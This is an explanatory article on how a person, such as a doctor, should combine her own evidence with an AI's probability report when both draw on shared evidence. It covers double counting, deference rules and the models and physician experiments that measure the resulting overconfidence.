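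Conditional independence matters most between the doctor's private evidence (the symptom) and the AI's new evidence (the note). The symptom may be related to the test result, for example because both are stronger in advanced disease, but the doctor can allow for this by asking how much the symptom adds in patients who have already tested positive. The AI can do the same with the note. Neither of them alone can allow for a connection between the symptom and the note. If the note records an earlier episode of the same symptom, it may add nothing to what the patient has just told the doctor. The right answer is then 75%, but the rule still gives 86%. The doctor would be double counting again, even though the AI never received what the patient told her.

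When two pieces of evidence are dependent, the rule can also miss what they show together. Suppose the dealer has a letter that dates the painting to 1890, and the AI has a record that the maker of the canvas opened in 1895. Neither fact alone changes its holder's probability of forgery, but together they show that something is wrong. The rule uses only the two probabilities and the shared position, and none of these contains the contradiction. To find it, the dealer and the AI would have to exchange the evidence itself.

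The evidence may also be only partly shared. If the doctor reads a test strip by eye and a machine reads the same strip for the file, the two readings together are worth more than one item of evidence but less than two. Shao and colleagues calculated the value of several noisy reports from one source, each 65% reliable. Three agreeing reports are worth three single ones if their errors are independent, 1.7 if their correctness is correlated at 0.3, 1.3 if it is correlated at 0.6, and exactly one if they are copies. Treating the machine's reading as a copy of the doctor's would therefore discard a little evidence, unless both always make the same mistakes.

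### Knowing how much is shared, but not what

Statisticians studied overlapping evidence long before AI reports existed. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Zeckhauser, 1971) illustrates the problem with examiners who must agree on a grade for a doctoral candidate. Each has understood some answers that the others could not judge, and all have understood some of the same answers, but working out which ones would be awkward and difficult.

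In Zeckhauser's mathematical example, two investigators want to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of 1. One has 30 observations with an average of 3.93, and the other has 40 with an average of 4.25. They know that 10 observations appear in both samples, but not which 10. Naive combination would treat the two samples as 70 observations. Only 60 are distinct, and the two averages together provide only as much information as about 54.5 independent observations. For sample sizes a and b with m shared observations, the effective number of observations is ab(a + b − 2m)/(ab − m²).

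The investigators lose the equivalent of 5.5 observations because they can't subtract the common ones. If they knew that the 10 common observations averaged 4.5, they could remove them once from the combined total and get a mean of 4.05 from 60 observations. If the common ones averaged 3.7, the mean would be 4.18. Since they don't know, the best they can do is weight each average by the number of observations that only that investigator has, 20 and 30, which gives 4.12. In the subtraction rule, this means they know how much evidence is in s but not its values. The doctor is better placed because she has the shared evidence and can read her own test result. She is in the investigators' position only if she knows that the AI used some of her evidence but not which items.

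Clemen (1987), also titled *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied the problem for a single decision maker instead of a group. The decision maker must form a probability distribution from the opinions of experts who share some information. Clemen worked through examples with normal distributions, like Zeckhauser's, and Bernoulli examples, in which each observation is a yes or a no.

In the yes-or-no case, the opinions alone are not enough. In a coin-toss example from *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025), one person has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses and another has seen 3 heads in 10, so both estimate a 30% chance of heads. If they watched different tosses, they have 110 between them, but any tosses they both watched must be counted only once. Someone given only the two estimates cannot tell how many tosses each person saw or how many they both saw. Babic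 and colleagues conclude that people should combine their evidence rather than their probabilities wherever they can identify what they share, as two doctors can if both have measured a patient's temperature and blood pressure.

When a listener knows only how much evidence two probability reports share, combining them is messy even in a simple game. Weatherson imagines an urn of 25 black and 25 white marbles, one of them secretly marked. An expert sees a jar that holds the marked marble and nine others. If seven of the ten are white, she reports a 70% probability that the marked one is white. Someone then swaps some of the unmarked marbles for fresh ones from the urn and shows the jar to a second expert, who also reports 70%. If no marbles were swapped, the listener should stay at 70%, and if all nine were swapped, the listener should move to 84%. Weatherson found no simple formula for the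 cases in between and computed the answers by brute force. They lie close to a straight line between the two extremes, so a listener who thinks about half of the evidence is shared could settle on 77%.

### How robots keep track of what they share

Engineers apply the subtraction rule to teams of robots and sensors that share their estimates with one another. Ahmed (2019), in *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations*, gives the standard form, which multiplies two robots' probability distributions and divides by the distribution based on their common information alone. These distributions are over something like the position of a lost hiker rather than over true and false, but the reasoning is the same. Ahmed warns that if robots fail to account for common information, they eventually become overconfident and wrong across the whole network, which engineers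 also call "rumor propagation".

A robot has to know the common information to divide by it. Robots usually track it with a channel filter, a running record attached to the link between two robots that holds the estimate based on the data both already have. When a new message arrives, the robot divides by the estimate in the filter before it updates. According to *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021), working systems had used this method for two decades, including teams of search drones and mixed teams of humans and robots.

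The channel filter works if there is only one path between any two robots, as *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022) explains. If robot A sends a sighting to B and C, and B then passes its updated estimate to C, the sighting reaches C twice, and the record on the link between B and C does not show that C already had it. To handle such loops, the robots must keep a pedigree, a history of where every piece of information has been, which Ahmed describes as cumbersome and computationally expensive. Even without loops, two robots that simplify their equations differently can end up with different versions of the common estimate and so no longer subtract the same thing, which is also the doctor's problem when she and the AI disagree about the weight of the test.

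A hospital could give the doctor something like a channel filter by logging which entries in the patient's file went into the AI's prompt. However, the log would miss evidence that arrived second-hand, like the sighting that came through B.

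## When should the verifier simply adopt the AI's report?

In the original case, where the doctor has only the positive test, she should adopt the AI's 67%. The argument for adopting a report outright, or deferring to it fully, has three premises:

- the AI used all of my evidence
- it weighed that evidence at least as well as I would
- it states the probability that it reached

The conclusion is that my evidence gives me no reason to move away from the report, either up or down.

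To see why, suppose a clerk sorts the 10,000 patients with the complaint into groups, so that everyone in a group has the same test result and the same old records. An AI that calculates correctly reports, for each patient, the share of that patient's group who are ill. A positive test rules out the groups with negative results, but it can't change the share of ill patients within the remaining groups, because everyone in them tested positive. With longer files, many groups might receive a report of 67%. Two thirds of the patients in each of these groups would be ill, so the share would still be two thirds among those that remained after the test ruled some out.

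### Evidence in the prompt that the AI ignored

Suppose the test result is in the AI's prompt, but the AI overlooks it and reports 18%, based only on the prior and the note. The doctor knows the result was in the prompt, so she assumes the AI used it and lowers her probability from 50% to 18%. The right answer is still 67%. If she did this for all 810 patients with a positive test and the note, she would expect about 147 of them to be ill, but 540 are.

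She can't detect the problem from the figure alone. An AI that had used the test would also report 18% if it had found evidence in the records that was 4.5 times as probable in healthy patients as in ill ones. In that case, she should adopt the report. Lange (2025) warns in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the general success of AI systems may lead users to assume that a system has already taken their reasons into account.

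A good track record doesn't remove the difficulty. The AI that overlooks the test is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match frequencies. It reports 18% for 3,300 of the 10,000 patients, and 600 of those are ill. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) links calibration to deference, because someone who knows that a forecaster is calibrated can expect its probabilities to match future frequencies. That reasoning works for a colleague who knows nothing else about the patient. The doctor also knows that her patient tested positive, and 67% of patients with both a positive test and the note are ill.

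Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, use track records to defend preemptionism, a strong form of deference in which an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. They argue that if the authority reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own judgment will make you less accurate. But a track record covers all cases together, and in a particular case the verifier may have evidence the AI lacks. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, rejects Zagzebski's preemptionism for courts and for any other setting where people can publicly justify relying on experts.

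Lange also rejects preemptionism for AI and proposes that users defer unless the claim lies outside the domain in which the AI has been validated, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider. The last exception covers the doctor whose patient has told her about a symptom not in the file.

Lange calls this a total evidence view because the user adds the AI's output to their own reasons rather than replacing them. The doctor in the original case gets the same number on both views, because the report already reflects the prior and her test.

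### Poor weighing and altered figures

An AI can use all the evidence and still weigh it badly. If it gives the positive test a likelihood ratio of 90 instead of 9, it reports 95%, the same figure the doctor would reach by counting the test twice.

Full deference also isn't justified just because the AI weighs evidence at least as well as the verifier. If both sometimes misjudge what the evidence supports, and they err independently, the verifier's own judgment can still add something. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn et al., 2016) gives an example of two meteorologists with the same data. Each knows that the data support a probability of rain of either 60% or 40%, and each is 75% sure of having read the data correctly. If both read the data as supporting 60%, each starts with a 55% probability of rain (0.75 × 60% plus 0.25 × 40%). Once they learn that they agree,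 they can be 90% sure of that reading, which raises the probability of rain to 58%.

So agreement can justify more confidence even when all the evidence is shared, but here it can never take the meteorologists above 60%, however many colleagues agree. Their agreement is evidence about what the data support, but the data still count only once. If one meteorologist judged the data perfectly, the other should simply adopt that meteorologist's figure. The verifier should therefore defer fully only if the AI weighs the evidence correctly, or does so much better than she does that her own assessment adds almost nothing.

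The AI may also report a different probability from the one it calculated. For example, a hospital could cap displayed probabilities at 50% until a doctor has confirmed the diagnosis. If the AI calculated 67%, it would then show 50%. A doctor who saw this figure and knew about the cap could infer only that the calculated probability was at least 50%. If the software instead halved the odds in every report and she knew this, she could recover the original odds by doubling the reported ones.

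Sometimes the report itself is a reason to doubt the premises. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, would believe a forecaster who was confident of snow, but would conclude that one who was confident of a rain of eggplants was crazy. He thinks complete deference is appropriate only in highly idealized cases. Suppose the AI reported 99.99% to the doctor, whose own odds are 1 to 1. To adopt the report, the doctor would have to believe that the AI had found new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. It might be more likely that the file was misread.

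### Trusting an AI for what it knows or for how it judges

Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, a paper about how objective chances should guide belief, distinguishes two kinds of expert. People trust a database expert for having more information than they do, and an analyst expert for being good at judging how strongly evidence bears on a claim. An AI that has read every page of a patient's file is a database expert on the old records, even if it is a poor judge of what they mean.

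Elga likewise separates deferring to someone's information from deferring to their judgment, and states a formula for each situation. Write P for the verifier's probabilities, P′ for the AI's, H for the claim and X for the verifier's private evidence. The vertical bar means "given". A verifier who defers to both the AI's information and its judgment satisfies:

P(H | the AI has probabilities P′) = P′(H)

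Elga calls an advisor treated in this way an expert. A verifier who defers to the AI's judgment, but has evidence that the AI lacks, should instead satisfy:

P(H | the AI has probabilities P′) = P′(H | X)

Elga calls this kind of advisor a guru. In his example, a forecaster gives rain a probability of 5%, unaware that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should adopt the probability the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding, not the 5%.

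The guru formula, rather than the expert formula, fits an AI that lacks some of the verifier's evidence. Suppose the patient has told the doctor about the symptom, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, but the AI doesn't know about it. The expert formula leaves the symptom out and gives 67%. The guru formula gives 86%, the probability that the AI would report if it also knew about the symptom. The subtraction rule gives the same result. When the verifier has no private evidence, X is empty and the expert and guru formulas agree.

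The guru formula also relies on the AI to judge how much X matters. If the AI gave the symptom a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, the formula would put the doctor's probability at 75% instead of 86%. She should accept this if she trusts the AI to weigh evidence. If she trusts it only to retrieve records, she should ask what it found in them and weigh the note herself.

In principle, the formula prevents double counting even if the doctor is wrong about what the AI has used. Suppose she thinks the AI has not seen the test and asks for its probability given a positive result. An AI that has already used the test, and recognizes it as the same one, will answer 67% again. If she instead multiplies the odds for 67% by 9 herself, she counts the test twice and gets 95%.

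### When agreement should raise both people's confidence

Full deference never takes the verifier beyond the AI's figure. Easwaran and colleagues defend a rule that can take two people beyond both of their figures. They call it Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", where a credence is a person's degree of belief. If one person gives a claim a probability of p and the other gives it q, both should move to:

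pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This is the same as multiplying their odds. In an example that Easwaran and colleagues take from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is right, and an equally qualified colleague who works out the dose separately is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although the colleague has just confirmed the result. Multiplying their odds, about 32 and 24, raises both doctors' confidence to 99.9%.

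The rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if the probability that the other person reports q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false. A report of 80% is then four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio equals its odds of 4 to 1. Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a shortcut because few people have a view in advance about how probable each possible report would be.

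Under this assumption, a report of 50% is no evidence either way, so two people who both report 40% move down to 31%. If the prior was 10%, moving down is a mistake, because multiplying the raw odds counts the prior twice. Easwaran and colleagues allow for such cases by shifting the break-even point (the report that counts as no evidence) and dividing by its odds.

The rule also assumes that the two people's evidence is conditionally independent, so it is right only for separate evidence. Easwaran and colleagues show that if n people share a piece of evidence and agree on its weight, the rule counts it n times. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chance, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. The rule therefore counts shared evidence twice.

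Shifting the break-even point also corrects this, and amounts to the subtraction rule. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends in Southern California who want to know whether Saturday will be sunny. They all know that 80% of days there are sunny. If one friend says the chance of sun on Saturday is 80%, the others have learned nothing new, so the break-even point should be 80%.

Full deference is again a special case. Suppose two people share all their information and agree on a probability, and then one of them collects more evidence. The other person's break-even point is her own probability, as it was for the doctor with only a positive test, so her odds cancel out and she adopts the first person's new probability.

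### Does a judgment make the evidence behind it irrelevant?

If the doctor adopts the report, it may seem that she can forget about the test. Philosophers have debated a similar question about a person's own judgments. Suppose a rational person judges from some evidence that a claim is true. Her judgment is a reason for others to believe the claim, but she would be double counting if she treated the evidence and her own judgment as two separate reasons.

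One way to avoid double counting is to hold that the judgment screens off the evidence, a view Weatherson (2009) examines in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*. One fact screens off another if, once you have the first, the second makes no further difference. For example, fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there, the fingerprints add nothing. Another way to avoid double counting is to hold that the evidence screens off the judgment, so that someone who has the evidence gains nothing from the fact that she made the judgment.

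Weatherson argues that several philosophers need the principle that judgments screen evidence, though they do not state it. One is Elga, who holds that if you and an equally good judge reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, you should give both conclusions equal weight. Otherwise, Elga argues, you could decide you are the better judge merely by noting your disagreements and assuming that the other person made most of the mistakes. Weatherson replies that if you have weighed the evidence correctly, you can see that the other person has not, unless your own judgment has somehow made the evidence unavailable to you.

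Christensen's case of a tired doctor seems to favour the principle. After 36 hours awake, the doctor should be less confident in a diagnosis, even though the medical evidence hasn't changed. Weatherson answers that the doctor should have the diagnosis checked before acting on it, but that this doesn't show the diagnosis has become less probable.

Weatherson then reverses the example, so that doctors who have been on duty for 12 hours tend to be too cautious. Helen, who has worked that long, concludes that a drug is probably right for her patient but might do harm, and that further tests would settle the matter. If only her judgment counted, she should correct it for excessive caution and prescribe the drug without the tests. Weatherson calls this a "horrible breach of good medical practice", because the evidence that the drug might be harmful still counts.

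Weatherson's other objection is a regress. If a judgment replaces the evidence behind it, the person can make a second judgment based on the first, which then replaces the first, and so on until no evidence is left. A defender could reply that rational people only make judgments they would repeat after learning they had made them. Weatherson's counterexample is someone who knows they are slightly overconfident about baseball. Every probability they reach, except 0%, 50% and 100%, would need a small correction, yet none of those three is sensible when a strong team plays a weak one. A defender could also stop the regress at the first judgment, but Weatherson sees no reason to stop there instead of at the evidence.

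The doctor can decide what to do with the AI's report without a general principle about judgments. Once she has a correctly calculated report of 67%, the test makes no further difference, so the report screens off the test. The reverse is not true, because the report still raises her probability from 50% to 67% when she already has the test. If she then reads the old records, finds the note and calculates correctly, she no longer needs the report.

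The report screens off the test only if the AI used the test and weighed it correctly. Weatherson's objections are a good reason for the doctor to keep the result in mind in case the AI did not. If the AI reports 18%, a doctor who remembers the positive test can look in the file for something that would justify so low a figure. If she finds only the note, which favours the disease, she has good reason to think the AI ignored her test.

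## How much overconfidence does double counting cause, and when does it change decisions?

In the original case, double counting raised the doctor's estimate from the correct 67% to 95%. The size of the error depends on how much evidence the verifier and the AI share and how strong that evidence is. Kong and colleagues built a model for calculating the error. It extends an earlier model by the same six researchers, published as Amin and colleagues.

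### A common pool of cues

The claim has a prior probability of 0.5. The verifier and the AI each see some of a pool of cues, which are small, conditionally independent items of evidence that are all equally informative. The overlap share λ is the fraction of the AI's cues that the verifier also has. If the AI has 20 cues and the verifier has 18 of those, λ is 0.9.

Each cue is a noisy measurement, like a blood value that tends to be higher in ill patients. It follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on whether the claim is true. The information in each cue is the squared distance between the two means divided by twice the variance, and a party's capability is that amount multiplied by its number of cues.

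Write x for the verifier's log-odds and y for the AI's, in natural logarithms, and V and A for their capabilities. If the claim is true:

- x is normal with mean V and variance 2V
- y is normal with mean A and variance 2A
- the covariance of x and y is 2λA

If the claim is false, the means are −V and −A, and the variances and covariance stay the same. The means measure how far the evidence points towards the truth on average, and the variances measure how much it varies by chance. The covariance comes entirely from the shared cues, because chance variation in them affects both parties, and λA is the capability of those cues. A party that answers "yes" whenever its log-odds are positive is right 76.0% of the time if its capability is 1, and 67.3% if it is 0.4.

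A verifier who knows x, y, λ and both capabilities should multiply x by the first of these Bayesian weights and y by the second, then add the results:

- weight on the verifier's log-odds: (V − λA) / (V − λ²A)
- weight on the AI's log-odds: V(1 − λ) / (V − λ²A)

The two expressions are easier to read after dividing each numerator and denominator by V. The first numerator becomes the fraction of the verifier's evidence that is private, and the second becomes the fraction of the AI's evidence that is new. Both denominators become 1 minus the product of the shared fraction of the verifier's evidence and the shared fraction of the AI's, which keeps the shared evidence from counting for too little.

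If the verifier and the AI share no cues, her evidence and the AI's report both get a weight of 1, and naive combination is correct. If the AI has all of the verifier's cues, her evidence gets a weight of 0 and the report gets 1, so she should adopt the report. If she has all of the AI's cues and some of her own, her evidence gets a weight of 1 and the report gets 0.

These weights are for a verifier who knows how much evidence is shared but not which items are shared, like the two investigators with 10 observations in common. A verifier who can identify the shared evidence should instead use the subtraction rule, which loses no information.

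### Two reports of 80%

If the parties are equally capable, both weights become (1 − λ)/(1 − λ²) = 1/(1 + λ), so the correct log-odds are (x + y)/(1 + λ). Naive combination gives x + y, which is too large by a factor of 1 + λ.

The factor comes from the noise in the shared cues. With an even prior, normally distributed log-odds are calibrated only if their variance is twice their mean. Both x and y meet this condition. Their sum has mean 2V, so its variance should be 4V, but the covariance between x and y raises it to 4V(1 + λ). Dividing the sum by 1 + λ makes its variance twice its mean again.

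Suppose the verifier's own probability and the AI's report are both 80%. Combining them naively gives 94%, however much of their evidence overlaps.

| Overlap share λ | Correct probability | Naive combination | False claims per 100 (naive verifier expects 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% | 6 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 94% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 94% | 14 |
| 1 | 80% | 94% | 20 |

The correct figure would be 93% at an overlap of about 0.1, which is roughly what Kong and colleagues estimate for exam questions in the ChatBench dataset.

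*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For example, two equally capable parties who share half their evidence are worth 2/1.5, or about 1.33, independent parties.

Because the factor applies to the log-odds, the error in the odds grows with the strength of the evidence. With complete overlap, the naive odds are the square of the correct odds. Two reports of 60% combine to give 69%, a modest exaggeration. Two reports of 95% combine to give 99.7%, so the verifier expects one error in about 360 claims when there will be one in 20.

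In this symmetrical case, double counting affects only the verifier's confidence. The naive verifier and the Bayesian one always give the same yes-or-no answer, because dividing log-odds by a positive number cannot change their sign. If each party has a capability of 1 and λ is 0.5, both verifiers are right 79.3% of the time.

Double counting does its harm when the probabilities themselves are scored. Log loss, one of the measures that Kong and colleagues use, is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, so it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.69. A verifier with a capability of 1 scores 0.49 alone. If she then counts an exact copy of her own evidence as an independent report, none of her yes-or-no answers change and her accuracy stays at 76.0%, but her score worsens to 0.57. That loses more than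 a third of her improvement over answering 50%.

### When the answer itself changes

Double counting did change the art dealer's yes-or-no answer, since naive combination gave 88% and the right answer was 27%. But he knew how strongly the shared certificate favoured authenticity, while the model's verifier knows only λ. Averaged over everything the shared cues might be, two reports of 73% still favour the claim. With capabilities of 1 and λ at 0.5, identifying the shared cues would raise her accuracy from 79.3% to 80.7%.

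For someone who knows the shared evidence, naive combination adds the weight of that evidence to the log-odds one time too many. With a cut-off of 50%, this changes the decision only if the shared evidence points against the correct log-odds and outweighs them. The dealer's correct log-odds were −1 and the certificate's weight was +3, so naive combination gave +2 and the wrong decision.

Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, analysed this kind of error without assuming normally distributed cues. They studied a classifier that treats all attributes as conditionally independent given the class. Their example has an even prior and three attributes. Two of the attributes are identical, so the classifier counts the same evidence twice, and the third is separate.

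Suppose the copied attribute alone supports a probability of 70% and the separate one alone supports 25%. The correct odds are 7/3 × 1/3, which gives 44%, but counting the copied attribute twice gives 64%. The program then answers "yes" when it should answer "no", because the separate attribute outweighs the copied one when the copied one is counted once but not when it is counted twice. In a square plot of every possible pair of probabilities, double counting changes the answer in two narrow regions that together cover about a tenth of the area.

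Domingos and Pazzani note that the program can choose the right class even when its probability is far off, such as 99% when the true probability is 51%. They also compared it with other learning programs on 28 datasets, many with strongly dependent attributes. Its average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 77.2% for a decision-tree program, which can account for dependence.

However, a 50% cut-off is a special case. If the doctor gives a drug whenever disease is more likely than not, the correct 67% and the double-counted 95% lead to the same treatment. If the drug is dangerous and she gives it only above 90%, double counting makes her treat a patient she should not. Similarly, two equally capable parties with λ at 0.5 must each report about 84% for the correct combination to reach 90%, but naive combination reaches 90% when each reports 75%.

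### When the AI is weaker or stronger than the verifier

If the capabilities differ, double counting can also reduce accuracy at the 50% cut-off. Kong and colleagues consider a verifier who neglects the overlap and answers according to the sign of x + ty, where t is her trust in the AI. Full trust is t = 1, which is naive combination. Her accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below

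(V + tA) / √(2(V + t²A + 2tλA))

The numerator is the signal in her combined log-odds, and the denominator is the noise. The term 2tλA is the extra noise from counting the shared cues twice.

They compare this verifier with the verifier alone and the AI alone. Two thresholds separate the regions in which each is most accurate:

- AI assistance improves on the verifier alone if A is above V(t + 2λ − 2)/t
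- the AI alone is more accurate than the assisted verifier if A is above V(2t − 1 + √((2t − 1)² + 8tλ))/(4tλ)

With full trust, the first threshold is V(2λ − 1), so a weak AI can do harm only if λ is above 0.5, meaning that the verifier already has more than half of the AI's evidence. The next table gives the regions for a verifier with a capability of 1. The AI's capability cannot exceed 1/λ, because the AI can't share more cues than the verifier has.

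| Overlap share λ | Verifier alone is best | Assisted verifier is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never | A up to 2.73 | A from 2.73 to 4 |
| 0.5 | never | A up to 1.62 | A from 1.62 to 2 |
| 0.75 | A below 0.5 | A from 0.5 to 1.22 | A from 1.22 to 1.33 |
| 0.9 | A below 0.8 | A from 0.8 to 1.07 | A from 1.07 to 1.11 |

Suppose a verifier has 50 cues and a capability of 1, while an AI has 20 cues and a capability of 0.4. The verifier has 18 of the AI's 20 cues, so λ is 0.9. Alone, she is right 76.0% of the time. If she fully trusts the AI's report, her accuracy falls to 75.2%, because the two new cues don't make up for the noise added by counting the other 18 twice. The Bayesian weights, about 0.95 on her own evidence and 0.15 on the report, would have raised her accuracy to only 76.1%.

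Double counting harms the verifier's calibration much more than her accuracy. Alone, her average confidence in her answers is 76%, which matches her accuracy. With the AI, her average confidence rises to 81% while her accuracy falls to 75%. Only 81% of the claims to which she gives a 90% probability are true. Her log loss rises from 0.49 to 0.53, which erases 18% of her improvement over answering 50%, while the drop in accuracy erases only 3% of her improvement over guessing.

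Under the accuracy formula, if the verifier fully trusts the AI's report and the prior is even, assistance lowers the verifier's accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points, regardless of how much their evidence overlaps or how capable each is.

At the other end of the table, the assisted verifier does worse than the AI because she counts her own cues twice. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the AI has a capability of 2, so it has all of the verifier's cues and as many others. The AI alone is right 84.1% of the time. The verifier should adopt its report, but she adds her own cues to it again and is right 82.9% of the time. A Bayesian verifier would never do worse than the AI, so the shortfall comes only from how this verifier combines the evidence.

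### Why distrust can offset double counting

A verifier who gives the AI's log-odds too little weight also double counts the shared cues less. With the 50 and 20 cues, lowering her trust from 1 to 0.5 raises her accuracy from 75.2% to 75.9%. At a trust of one third, she does as well as she would alone. At 0.16, she reaches 76.1%, the same accuracy as with the Bayesian weights, because 0.16 is the ratio between those weights. Her log-odds are then only about 6% too large, so she is also nearly calibrated, even though she still doesn't know that any evidence is shared.

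Distrust improves accuracy in this way only if the AI is weaker than the verifier. If the two are equally capable, the Bayesian weights are equal, so full trust gives the best yes-or-no answers and distrust can improve only calibration. If the AI is stronger, a verifier who neglects the overlap should give the AI's report extra weight. When λ is 0.5, halving trust also lowers the capability at which the AI alone overtakes the assisted verifier, from 1.62 to 1.41.

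Kong and colleagues therefore advise against always aiming for full trust. They estimate that people in ChatBench gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have. Such underweighting would protect someone using a weak, redundant AI but reduce accuracy for someone using a strong one.

### Why a stronger AI may overlap just as much

In the model, a more capable AI has more cues, but the verifier already has the same share of them on average. Suppose the pool contains 100 cues, of which the verifier has 30, and the AI draws its cues at random. An AI with 20 cues will share 6 of them with the verifier on average, and an AI with 80 will share 24. The overlap is 30% of the AI's cues in both cases because the verifier has 30% of the pool. The verifier's private evidence, meaning the cues she has and the AI lacks, falls from 24 cues with the first AI to 6 with the second.

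Amin and colleagues allow for cues that the AI can never see, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside. If the AI can reach 80 of the 100 cues and the verifier has 20 of those 80, λ settles near 25% however many the AI collects. They expect λ to stay stable across model generations as long as the sources of information stay the same. A new kind of sensor could lower λ, and a doctor who starts reading the records the AI reads could raise it.

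Random sampling is a strong assumption. Kong and colleagues note that two AIs with different training data or objectives can overlap differently with the same person. They suggest that developers could train an AI to supply what people lack, which would improve the assisted verifier's accuracy even if the AI's own accuracy stayed the same.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

The even prior matters most, because with it, exaggerated log-odds can still have the right sign. With an uneven prior, the evidence has to outweigh the prior, so exaggerating the evidence can change the answer. Suppose the prior is 10% and the verifier, with a capability of 1, counts a copy of her own evidence as an independent report. Her accuracy falls from 90.9% to 88.5%, below the 90% she would get by always answering "no". With an even prior, the same mistake did not reduce her accuracy. Kong and colleagues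 prove that if, with an even prior, the assisted verifier does worse than the verifier alone or the AI alone, she does no better than that party with any other prior.

The Bayesian weights also assume that the verifier knows both her own capability and the AI's. She wouldn't need to if their evidence didn't overlap, because a calibrated report of 80% should get the same weight whether it comes from a strong AI or a weak one. With λ at 0.5, the correct weight on the AI's log-odds is 0.57 if the AI is half as capable as the verifier, 0.67 if they are equally capable and 1 if the AI is twice as capable. A verifier who misjudges the AI's capability will use the wrong weights even if she knows λ exactly.

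The assumption that all cues are equally informative is less important. If some are stronger than others, the formulas still hold as long as λ measures the share of the AI's capability that comes from shared cues. The normal distribution is a reasonable approximation when each party's judgment is based on many weak cues. It is a poor approximation for the doctor, because most of her evidence is one positive test.

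The regions depend on how the verifier is scored. In the earlier model, Amin and colleagues had the verifier estimate a number, such as a blood pressure, and scored the squared error. With full trust, a weak AI again does harm only if λ is above 0.5. But if the prior is worth as much as the verifier's own evidence, the assisted verifier is never the best of the three above an overlap of 0.75. In the yes-or-no model, she is still the best over a narrow range at 0.9. The worked case also looks worse under squared error. With the same capabilities of 1 and 0.4 and λ at 0.9, naive use of the AI raises the error by 8%, from 0.50 to 0.54. Squared error penalizes every distortion of the estimate, whereas a yes-or-no score is unaffected by distortions that leave the answer on the same side.

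## Do people and language models discount a report that already uses their evidence?

The calculations so far are for a verifier who ignores the overlap completely. Several research groups have tested whether real verifiers do this. In the experiment closest to the doctor's case, practising doctors judged patients after seeing a test result and an AI's prediction based partly on that result.

### Physicians who knew that the AI had used their test

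Huang and colleagues surveyed 372 primary care physicians in Denmark in late 2025. The physicians read short descriptions of invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the probability of an infection, first from the description alone and then after seeing a diagnostic result. They also said whether they would prescribe antibiotics.

In the first part of the survey, each physician assessed six patients and saw one result per patient. Some physicians saw a urine dipstick result, while others saw a prediction from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's records and the current dipstick result. Each result was either positive or negative.

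In the second part, every physician assessed three more patients, all with mild symptoms, and saw both the dipstick result and the AI's prediction. Huang and colleagues randomly assigned the physicians to two groups. They told 177 physicians that the AI had used the dipstick result, and repeated this beneath the result on every screen. They told the other 195 that the AI had not used it. The stated accuracy of each result was the same for both groups.

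The right response depends on whether the AI had already used the dipstick result. For about half of the physicians, a positive AI prediction had a likelihood ratio of 2 and a positive dipstick had a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If the AI had not used the dipstick, two positive results should multiply the odds by 2.8. If the AI had fully used it, the odds should only double, because the dipstick adds nothing. The other physicians saw a more accurate pair of results, for which the two factors were 6 and 3.

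The physicians' probabilities moved by an average of about 21 percentage points in both groups. The difference between the groups was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 points either way. If the physicians had applied Bayes' rule to their own starting probabilities, those with overlapping results would have moved 7.3 points less than the others.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the two results together changed the physicians' odds. The next table converts their estimates from log-odds into factors, averaged over both levels of accuracy.

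| Results | Had the AI used the dipstick? | Right change in the odds | Physicians' change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | Yes | × 2.4 | × 3.1 |
| Both positive | No | × 4.2 | × 3.0 |
| Both negative | Yes | ÷ 4.7 | ÷ 4.1 |
| Both negative | No | ÷ 10.7 | ÷ 3.9 |

So the physicians ignored what they knew about the overlap. After two positive results, they multiplied their odds by about 3 in both groups, less than the 4.2 that naive combination would have given. This was too much when the AI had used the dipstick and too little when it had not. After two negative results, they changed their odds too little in both groups.

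The physicians also gave too little weight to their starting probabilities, which pushed low estimates upwards. On these averages, a physician who began at 20% would have reached 54% after two overlapping positive results, when the right answer was 38%. After two separate positive results, the same physician would have reached 53%, close to the right answer of 51%.

The error also affected treatment. Huang and colleagues compared decisions by the same physicians about patients with the same mild symptoms. The physicians prescribed antibiotics in 8% of cases after a positive AI prediction alone. The rate was 8.4 percentage points higher, about double, when they saw an equally accurate AI prediction together with a positive dipstick that they knew the AI had already used. This comparison includes only 130 decisions, and the cases with two results always came later in the survey, so some of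 the rise may have another cause. Redundant negative results made no visible difference, but physicians hardly ever prescribed after a negative AI prediction, so the rate could barely fall further.

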